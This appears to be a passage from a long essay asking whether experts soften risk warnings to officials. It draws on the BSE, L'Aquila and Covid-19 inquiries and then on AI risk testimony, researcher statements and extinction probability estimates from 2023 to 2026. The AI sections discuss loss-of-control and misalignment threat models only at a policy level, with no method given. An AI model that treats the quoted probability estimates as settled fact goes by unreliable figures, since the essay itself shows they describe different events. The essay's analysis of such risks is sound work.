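The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that colleagues who discussed such disasters cared too much about public relations. His essay circulated online as *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). Others had similar worries about a later collider near Geneva. According to a summary of the New York Times' *Gauging a Collider’s Odds of Creating a Black Hole* (2008), some experts thought that scientists' hype and lack of candour about the risks of their work could damage public trust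 in science.

The replies about the risk itself were strong. The Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* explains that heavy particles from space strike the Moon with far more energy than any collider can produce, and have not destroyed it. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, calculated from the long survival of the Earth and the cosmos that ten years of experiments carried a risk of at most 1 in 50 million. Physics World pointed out that a television programme had wrongly presented this upper limit as the actual probability. The 1 in 500 figure for reactors could be misread in the same way.

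Even so, "no chance" and "at most 1 in 50 million" are different claims. With about 6 billion people alive in 1999, a risk of 1 in 50 million would have meant 120 expected deaths, which a government might reasonably weigh against the value of the experiment. But a physicist's concern for public relations does not show that he was hiding a fear, since one who sincerely thought the danger was zero would have had just as much reason to avoid an alarming headline. The collider then ran for more than two decades without disaster.

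Physicists could also face consequences for discussing such dangers. Kapusta (2008) reports in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that two physicists described earlier accelerator experiments in a 1993 magazine article, and the FBI then put them on a watch list connected with the Unabomber, who sent bombs to scientists and others.

### Why archives favour warnings that came true

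People search an agency's files after a disaster, a lawsuit or a leak, and they look for whoever saw the problem coming. Hanauer's memo attracted new readers after 2011, when three reactors with pressure-suppression containments melted down at Fukushima in Japan. Few people would now read it if the plant had been built on higher ground, because the accident happened after a tsunami cut off the plant's power. Hanauer had worried mainly about steam bypassing the water or ice, so the memo is less prophetic than it looks.

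This kind of selection can make specialists seem much better at predicting disasters than they are. Suppose that engineers write 1,000 serious warnings and disasters follow 20 of them. Investigators later publish 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 980. A historian would then read 25 warnings, 60% of which came true, compared with 2% of all the warnings written. If every engineer had put the risk at 2%, they would have been right, but the historian would conclude that they had badly understated the danger, perhaps because they were afraid to speak.

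Historians who study only disasters and scandals will also miss warnings that officials heeded. In one little-known case, an AEC official named Richard Shay objected during a safety review of the Polaris submarine missile that the Navy had not done enough to stop a crew member from launching one without permission. The Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official agreed, the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay received a pay rise, according to the National Security Archive. In another little-known case, the Drell panel praised the government for its rapid attention to a safety problem with nuclear artillery shells.

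Selection bias affects the shuttle case most, because people looked for warnings after a crew had died. Fowler's letter became important without an accident, and lawyers wanted the reactor study because they suspected the AEC was hiding it. All of these cases are still good evidence that particular officials were told less than specialists knew, or were told late. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would have to choose files without regard to what happened afterwards, for example by reading every warning a safety office wrote in a given year and tracing who received each one.

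## Public inquiries into BSE, the L'Aquila earthquake and Covid-19

Like archival research, public inquiries usually examine advice after a disaster, but they can collect the documents systematically and question the people who wrote them. The inquiries into BSE (mad cow disease) and Covid-19, and the trials that followed the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy, examined advice that specialists gave while a worried public was watching. They show that some specialists were more worried than the public knew, and that others sincerely gave advice that turned out to be wrong.

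### The second sentence of the Southwood report

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease that didn't seem to harm people, and the vets suspected that cattle had caught it from feed containing the remains of infected sheep. If so, BSE might be harmless to people too. But nobody could be sure that it came from sheep, or that it would behave the same way in a new species.

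In 1988 the British government asked four scientists, led by the zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger from BSE. Their report, published in February 1989, called the risk to humans remote and said that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers needed to know both the probability and the consequences, because a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is a remote risk but still means 1,000 expected deaths.

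Ministers and officials spent years quoting the first statement without the second. A public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Nicholas Phillips, took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. It found that people had cited Southwood's report as if it were scientifically certain, when it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. From 1990 scientists found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. That weakened the comparison with scrapie, but the government kept using the report to reassure people.

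The scientists had also adjusted their recommendations to what they thought the government would accept. At their first meeting they insisted that farmers stop selling visibly sick cattle for food, and the government agreed. They did not recommend a ban on eating the brains of apparently healthy cattle, some of which were bound to be infected. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* quotes Southwood's explanation from 1996: "We felt it was a no-goer." He said the Ministry of Agriculture already thought the group's proposals were revolutionary. He said this after the danger had become clear, when he had a reason to say he had wanted to do more. But if his explanation is accurate, a minister who read the 1989 report could not have known whether the scientists thought brains were safe to eat or just expected him to refuse a ban.

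The ministry banned brains and some other offal from human food that November. By then one of its expert advisers had told officials in confidence that, as a private consultant, he had recommended a similar ban to the pet food industry. Ministers did not want manufacturers of pet food and meat products to act before the government did.

### What the Ministry of Agriculture left out

The agriculture ministry's specialists were franker about the risk from BSE in writing than its ministers were in public. Early in 1988 a senior official in its animal health group told colleagues that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk". In May 1990 the government's new advisory committee on BSE and related diseases said it would be wrong to state categorically that there was no risk to humans. Although the ministry had this better advice, the agriculture minister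 told the House of Commons the following month that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

In other cases the warning was weakened before it reached ministers. In 1990 the same committee drafted a paper for the chief medical officer, the government's most senior medical adviser. The draft said that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee that British beef was safe, and that the offal ban did not cover some tissues that had occasionally proved slightly infectious. Officials in two departments suggested changes. The official who sent the paper to ministers told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had been removed.

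Some specialists decided together not to mention a danger. At a ministry meeting in September 1989, several people brought up the problem of mechanically recovered meat, which machines strip from the bone and which can contain nerve tissue. According to the minutes, they could easily have to concede that other material, outside the proposed ban, might be dangerous too. The meeting "agreed not to raise it". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that the ministry had created this problem by telling people that beef was perfectly safe, because even a cheap precaution would then look like an admission that it had been wrong.

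Ministers were sometimes more cautious than their officials. In 1990 agriculture ministers had qualms about slaughterhouses removing cattle brains before cutting the meat from the head, a practice that could contaminate the meat. Civil servants talked them out of a ban by warning that it would lead to demands for similar action on spinal cords. In 1988, however, officials had recommended destroying sick cattle and compensating the farmers, and the minister had refused, partly because of the cost. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that removing the cases recorded up to the middle of that year would have cost about £1.5 million.

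The reassurance also made the precautions less effective. The ministry insisted that the offal ban was not scientifically necessary, so many of those who had to carry it out did not take it seriously. Inspectors who visited slaughterhouses unannounced in 1995 found that 48% were breaking the rules.

In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it had sincerely believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed. Even if he was right about what ministers believed, thinking the risk was small did not justify telling people there was none. Phillips also found that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone thought this was hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence,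 such as official correspondence about protecting exports.

The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in the UK. In 1999 one specialist thought there could be anywhere from 100 to a million more cases. Southwood's group was wrong that people were very unlikely to catch BSE, but the disaster was far smaller than some experts had feared.

### What the scientists said in L'Aquila and what residents heard

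By March 2009 small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. A local technician had alarmed people by predicting a large one from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March Italy's Civil Protection Department brought its commission on major risks to the city for a meeting of about an hour. On 6 April, at 3:30 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Prosecutors charged seven participants in the meeting with manslaughter. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, the charges covered about a tenth of the deaths. The prosecution argued that these victims had stayed indoors because they had been reassured. Many families in L'Aquila customarily left the house after a tremor, and two tremors had struck in the few hours before the earthquake.

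The trial evidence makes it possible to separate the scientists' own statements from those that officials made on their behalf.

| Occasion | Speaker | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call, 30 March | Guido Bertolaso, head of the Civil Protection Department | The meeting would be a "media operation" to calm people; a hundred small tremors were better than silence because they released energy |
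| Television interview, 31 March | Bernardo De Bernardinis, his deputy | Scientists had told him there was no danger because the ground was steadily releasing energy |
| In the meeting | Enzo Boschi, seismologist | A major earthquake was unlikely in the short term, but nobody could rule it out |
| In the meeting | Claudio Eva, seismologist | In such an area, nobody could say for certain that there would be no large earthquake |

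Investigators had recorded the phone call while looking into an unrelated matter. It shows that Bertolaso had decided the meeting's purpose, and had a reassuring explanation ready, before the scientists arrived. De Bernardinis, an expert on floods, gave the television interview shortly before the meeting, although Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial* places it afterwards. He therefore can't have been reporting the meeting's conclusions, but viewers who saw the interview later could easily have thought he was.

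Most seismologists reject the theory that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,800 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4, so even a hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4% as much. The scientists' own statements were reasonable, but they did not tell residents how the tremors had changed the risk. Suppose the chance of a major earthquake in an ordinary week was 1 in 100,000, and the tremors made it a hundred times more likely. The chance would still have been only 1 in 1,000. Both "unlikely" and "a hundred times more likely than usual" would have been accurate, but a family in an old stone house might have acted only on the second.

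After the scientists spoke, a regional official thanked them for statements that would allow her to reassure the public. The minutes record no objection from them. According to the indictment, some members of the commission also gave largely reassuring interviews to local media. This does not prove that the scientists were hiding a fear of a large earthquake. No known document shows that any of them privately expected one, and most series of small tremors end without one.

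In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad condemned the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. Science in the net's *Risk communication, Anglo-Saxon lessons* argues instead that the case was about how the seven had communicated a risk, not about seismology. The judge had in fact criticised them for assessing the danger superficially. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld this a year later. Bertolaso stood trial separately over the phone call, as Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial* reported, and was acquitted in 2016.

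In their final judgments, the courts held the official who had spoken for the scientists legally responsible and acquitted the scientists. The acquittal does not settle whether an adviser who hears an official misstate the science has a duty to correct it. If one of the seismologists had told a journalist that evening that the tremors were no protection against a large earthquake, residents would have been better informed, and officials would have found it hard to maintain their account.

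### Covid-19: experts who agreed and were wrong

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Its first report, published in July 2024 and covering pandemic preparations, found that groupthink among civil servants, experts and ministers was, on balance, a "systemic flaw", according to Civil Service World. Advisory groups "did not have sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views", in a passage quoted by The Independent. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question it enough, and many had no training in emergency planning.

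The Covid-19 inquiry's clearest finding was that the government had prepared for the wrong disease. Government planning concentrated on influenza, and David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that he kept coming back to how much time had gone into that. In its 2017 public risk register, the government estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in the UK. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. Some specialists may have privately doubted the estimate of 100, but the inquiry's findings do not show how many. "Groupthink" can mean that experts hid their doubts or that they never had any, and the remedy depends on which it was, as with the NASA managers' estimates for the space shuttle.

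Planners received one accurate warning in 2016, when the government learned that the UK could not cope well with a severe pandemic, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The government did not fix the problem, so more candour from its advisers might not have helped.

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covered political decisions during the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) called the response of the UK's four governments often "too little, too late". Experts contributed to the delay. According to Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, the attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March 2020, but the scientists did not advise changing policy because they did not know how widely it had spread.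 Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment.

In mid-March SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, thought that infections were doubling every five or six days, but the true figure was closer to three. Infections grow about sixfold in two weeks at the slower rate and about 25-fold at the faster one, so ministers had less time than they thought. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later said that scientists had also been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, the BBC reported. Advisers had expressed both views publicly at the time, which suggests that they believed them.

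Once the advisers had changed their minds, they gave all four governments "clear and compelling advice" to impose the lockdown of 23 March, according to North Edinburgh News' *COVID verdict*. Hallett concluded that the governments' failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths, Civil Service World reported. That figure comes from a model of an earlier lockdown. In February 2026 the head of the UK's statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry about how its report had presented modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*. In her third report, published the following month, Hallett found that healthcare systems "came close to collapse" (the inquiry's headline was *We coped, but only just*), so the advisers who had warned that the virus could overwhelm hospitals were not exaggerating.

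Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complained that the inquiry was too easy on expert advisers because it did not ask why they had accepted mistaken assumptions. One was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, which was an argument for starting them later.

### Vallance's evening notes

Vallance wrote notes most evenings during the pandemic. He told the inquiry that he wrote them to unwind and never meant anyone else to read them. They are therefore unusually good evidence of what a senior adviser thought at the time, although he also said that they recorded his immediate reactions and that he sometimes saw things differently later.

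In the extracts that the inquiry published, Vallance expresses more alarm about the government than about the virus. In May 2020 he wrote that the models could not settle whether to reopen schools and that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was bewildered. Other notes describe Johnson struggling with graphs and changing his mind. This may help explain the finding that ministers did not challenge advice enough, because a minister who can't follow a graph will find it hard to ask what is wrong with it. Civil Service World reported that Vallance also said in his evidence that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, regularly made claims without any grounds for them. Vallance made no such criticism in public at the time, when he and Hancock appeared together at press conferences.

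One gap between what advisers believed and what they said concerned the risk of infection. In August 2020 the government subsidised restaurant meals under a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out. Vallance told the inquiry that nobody had consulted him and that he would have advised that the scheme was very likely to increase transmission. Whitty joked privately that it was helping the virus. Neither said so publicly while the scheme was running. Rishi Sunak, who introduced it as chancellor, replied that the advisers had had several weeks to object at meetings with ministers and had not. Both accounts may be true, because advisers who learn of a policy from its announcement may think it is too late to stop it.

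### Politics and narrow questions

In two of the three cases, specialists seem to have ruled out measures because they expected governments or the public to reject them. Southwood's group did this with the ban on cattle brains. In April 2020 Reuters reported that the committees advising the British government had not studied a lockdown like China's until mid-March, because many members assumed that Britons would not accept one. Both assumptions proved wrong, because the government banned the brains within nine months of Southwood's report and most Britons obeyed the lockdown. An adviser can reasonably tell a minister that a measure seems politically impossible, but should also explain what it would achieve, because otherwise the adviser makes a political decision for the minister without the minister knowing.

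Governments also limited what experts could tell them by choosing the experts and the questions. An agriculture official told the BSE inquiry that the key was "setting up the Committee, who is on it, and the nature of their investigations". The ministry kept the Public Health Laboratory Service, which monitored new diseases, out of its BSE work. The Welsh chief medical officer recalled that officials feared its involvement would amount to admitting a possible risk to people. In L'Aquila, officials wanted to know whether the tremors meant a large earthquake was coming, which no scientist could tell them. Asking which buildings would collapse, and what their residents should do in the meantime, would have produced more useful advice. SAGE did not assess the economic cost of the measures it discussed, so ministers had to weigh its advice against cost information from elsewhere.

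Officials feared the public's reaction most in the BSE and L'Aquila cases. When the chief veterinary officer first told his minister about BSE, he warned that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" for drastic measures and harm exports. In the L'Aquila case, Bertolaso wanted to quieten rumours. In Britain in early 2020, officials worried more that people would stop following the rules than that they would panic.

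### Whether people panic

Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and have found that panic, in the sense of wild, selfish flight, is rare. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first, concluded that it happens mainly when people believe their way out is closing. Lee Clarke reached a similar conclusion in *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, a 2002 review of five decades of research. After the 2005 bombings of London's transport network, John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' accounts and found many descriptions of people helping strangers and few of selfish behaviour. People who behaved badly may have been less willing to describe it, but other survivors could still have done so.

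These studies mostly cover people who were already in danger, whereas officials usually worry about how people will react to a warning. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a better test of that reaction. The state's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave, about 3,400 people in all. Around 144,000 people within 15 miles left, roughly 42 times as many. They generally left in an orderly way, without panic, and drove to stay with relatives or friends. Officials and the plant's owner had contradicted one another for days, so some families may have left because they no longer knew whom to believe.

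Shoppers in March 2020 also reacted less wildly than the empty shelves suggested. The market research firm Kantar found that only 3% of people who bought dried pasta took extraordinary quantities. Most of the shortage that officials had feared came from millions of households buying slightly more than usual, which was a sensible enough decision for each of them.

The agriculture ministry's fear for the beef trade also proved justified. In the year after the March 1996 announcement, the value of the market for British beef fell by an estimated 36%, partly because of a ban on exports. But the fall came after years of assurances that beef was perfectly safe, so it cannot show how consumers would have reacted to a candid statement in 1988. Shoppers who switch from beef to chicken until scientists know more are also not panicking, even if farmers lose money as a result.

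Officials in L'Aquila wanted to calm residents, including families who spent the night outdoors or in their cars after a tremor. Doing this was uncomfortable, and few people could have kept it up every night through months of tremors, but it would have saved lives on the night of 5 April.

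## Testimony on AI: what lawmakers were told and what insiders said among themselves

The inquiries into BSE and Covid-19 could question advisers years later and read their private papers. Most of AI companies' internal papers are still secret, so the evidence on AI comes from hearing transcripts, written testimony, social media posts and what employees have told reporters. Some specialists softened their warnings for lawmakers, while others warned the same senators bluntly.

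### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

In May and June 2023 an adviser at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. The adviser, who writes under the name Orpheus, described them to another writer in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Orpheus was open about the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, but it was one item in a longer list of dangers and "rarely the main thing" Orpheus was trying to convey. In hindsight, Orpheus would have emphasised it more.

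Staff often asked about extinction, and Orpheus cited the one-sentence statement on it that many scientists signed that May. Staff heard less about how extinction might happen, though the cause affects what a government should do. In a later comment, Orpheus said that Washington's usual response to a dangerous new technology is to develop it before its adversaries do. That response makes sense if the main danger is a hostile country with powerful AI, but much less sense if it is misalignment, meaning that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

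The pressure to soften the message came more from other advisers than from officials. Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI policy before meeting officials in Washington. Most thought such meetings were important but were unsure how to approach them, and one prominent specialist asked Orpheus not to go. Orpheus found that the culture among these advisers discouraged people from saying what they believed and favoured messages that were likely to be well received.

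Congressional staff were more receptive than Orpheus had expected. Few dismissed extinction as science fiction, and some were already worried about it. The advisers may therefore have overestimated how much being frank would hurt them. But staff are polite to visitors, as Orpheus acknowledged, and only about four both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. Orpheus also thought that some advisers in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct. This is one person's recollection, and other advisers may have had different experiences.

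### Altman's worst fears

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, so he may have been half joking.

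On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee as OpenAI's chief executive. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs in reply, predicting that better ones would replace those that AI eliminated, and described OpenAI's latest model, GPT-4, as "a tool, not a creature".

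Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, told Blumenthal that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He also said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

Altman answered a question about the end of humanity by talking about employment, but the senator had suggested that topic himself. Altman's second answer was closer to the 2015 post but vague, since "significant harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

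Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the statement on extinction (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’*), so his testimony doesn't show that he was hiding his view from the public. He may have become less worried since 2015, or thought that a hearing about current products was the wrong place to discuss extinction. Still, a senator who relied on the hearing would have come away with a milder view of the danger than someone who read the news that month.

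### Blunt statements to senators

In July 2023 the same subcommittee heard from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 40 years of experience in AI. The opening summary of *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* warned of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability. Russell wrote that because nobody knows how to control such machines, achieving AGI would present potential catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction". He gave no probability. He recommended basic safety requirements and wanted regulators to take noncompliant systems off the market.

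Malo Bourgon was blunter that November in a written statement for a Senate forum on AI. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he wrote that if developers built such AI before learning how to align it with human interests, the most likely outcome was human extinction. He added that existing systems did not pose an existential threat. The extinction prediction appears on the third of the statement's five pages. The summary on the first page predicts only "a loss-of-control scenario", so anyone who read just the summary would have missed the prediction of extinction.

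Both men had less to lose by speaking frankly than most advisers do. Russell was an eminent professor, and Bourgon's institute was already known for such warnings. Officials could discount Bourgon's view more easily than Russell's, because Bourgon's institute exists to prevent the outcome he predicted.

At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, Republican congressman Eli Crane asked a panel of experts and executives whether any of them believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group, warned that the country could lose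 its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

Beall's reported answer was about a different danger from the one Crane had raised. Beall may have substituted one danger for the other, or the article may have left out the part where he answered Crane. Atkinson replied directly, and there is no sign that he privately believed anything else.

Thirteen days later, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol with two scientists from North America and two from China. All four agreed that a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was not an exaggeration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). Sanders wanted to warn people about AI and had chosen the speakers himself. The choice of speakers is enough to explain why lawmakers heard very different views at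 the two events, even if everyone was candid.

### Coxon's resignation

The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote on X that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

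Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

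These replies confirm that some senior people at Anthropic are very worried. They are weaker evidence that executives soften their views in public, because neither man said that any executive had done so. In making his claim, Coxon named no executives and gave no private figure to compare with a public one. His description of "the people building AI" may also have been too broad. In other comments, reported in Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he said that Anthropic employees understood the stakes well but OpenAI employees had not fully recognised the possible consequences.

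Hubinger's public and private views seem to have been similar. In late 2025 he wrote a document for Anthropic staff, and about a month later published an adapted version as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones.

The best evidence of what other employees said among themselves comes from a New York Times report, republished in The Irish Times, that drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several AI companies. It quoted the message that Coxon had said what everyone was already saying, and another from an Anthropic employee who wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public." These messages are useful because employees wrote them for colleagues, not for customers or investors. But reporters saw only what their sources chose to share, and people who disagreed with Coxon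 had less reason to contact a newspaper.

Employees at other companies then spoke out under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for regulation and briefs lawmakers, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". These statements fit Kuran's theory that people speak out once enough others have.

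But two months earlier, in July, about 1,400 people at leading AI companies had expressed concern in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to develop tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The letter said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone.

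The letter's phrase "emerging risks" is much milder than "could kill all humans", even though Hubinger's employer had signed it through its chief executive. Anyone seeking 1,400 signatures has to choose words that the more cautious signatories will accept, just as a committee does. After the letter, employees could hardly have thought they were alone in worrying. The main change in September was that more of them described the danger bluntly.

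### How governments responded

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the reaction to Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies should police safety themselves because emergency regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, as WVIA's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported. In late September, Trump signed an agreement setting out voluntary steps for the companies.

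Members of Congress from both parties were more alarmed. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had long argued for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said the country needed guardrails, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy accused AI companies of racing to build "a death machine". Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

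The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working with AI companies, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

These officials heard an unsoftened warning and still disagreed about what to do. Some had their own reasons to play it down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was eager to counter negative messages about AI before the November elections, according to people who spoke to The Straits Times for *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. More candour from advisers would probably not have changed the minds of officials like these.

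### A low risk now and a high one later

Soon after his first post, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low. According to the Hindustan Times article *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, a process he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

His two statements are consistent. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% in the first year and grew by half every year, the total over ten years would be about 11%. A specialist who believed this would tell an official that the risk was low if asked about today's models, but more than 10% if asked about the next decade. Bourgon made a similar distinction in 2023.

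A company can use an assessment of current risks to avoid forecasting future ones. Anthropic's August 2026 safety report rated the risk from certain kinds of misalignment as low, though with less confidence than before, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*. An official could mistake that rating for a forecast, but a report on current risks need not cover models the company plans to build next year.

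Hubinger's estimate also sounded smaller when others repeated it. In November, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, an article in The New Voice of Ukraine, reported that he saw a "nonzero chance" of AI destroying humanity within ten years. As with the Bay of Pigs, somebody had replaced a figure with a vague phrase, which in this case could describe even a one-in-a-million risk.

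### New York asks for a number

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath. Meta had agreed to take part, but the other three did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each representative to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was "remotely acceptable", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called this "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own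 adversary’* (2026).

Dwyer was right that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable to most people. The size of the risk still matters to legislators, who have to decide how much money, growth or military advantage to give up to reduce it. Her answer may have been candid, because a head of policy may have no estimate of her own and a company may have no official one.

But company leaders and researchers had given estimates elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several, and the table adds estimates from the Capitol and New York.

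| Speaker | What might happen | Probability | Period or condition reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | 10% to 20% | – |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | AI causes human extinction | Up to 20% | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | – |
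| Max Tegmark, physicist | Civilisation collapses | Probably much more than 20% | If AI development remains unregulated |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Humanity loses control of AI | More than 50% | On the current path |

These figures describe different events, so they shouldn't be averaged. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people would survive, so it doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger. Coxon told the council that losing control was more likely than not and "could end in human extinction", which doesn't mean that extinction was more likely than not. Axios also noted that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

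These public estimates make Coxon's claim about executives harder to assess. Amodei told a reporter 25%, so he is hardly hiding a belief that the risk is serious. He might still sound calmer in public than in private, or give colleagues a higher number, but nobody has published evidence of either. The record does show a difference between forums, with a chief executive giving a figure in an interview and company representatives giving none when they testified under oath.

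### Shares, rivals and exit agreements

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, only after a waiting period. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million, half of them unvested. If she warns the public and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $100,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses her salary and her $1 million in unvested shares. Fear of dismissal therefore gives her a much stronger reason to stay quiet than fear of a lower share price.

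Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Others have left so that they could talk freely about the risks of AI. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 for this reason, and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that this was part of why he resigned.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and said those who refused could lose their vested shares. He refused. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares, and it released former employees from the terms. Such agreements can keep officials from hearing former employees' criticism long after they leave.

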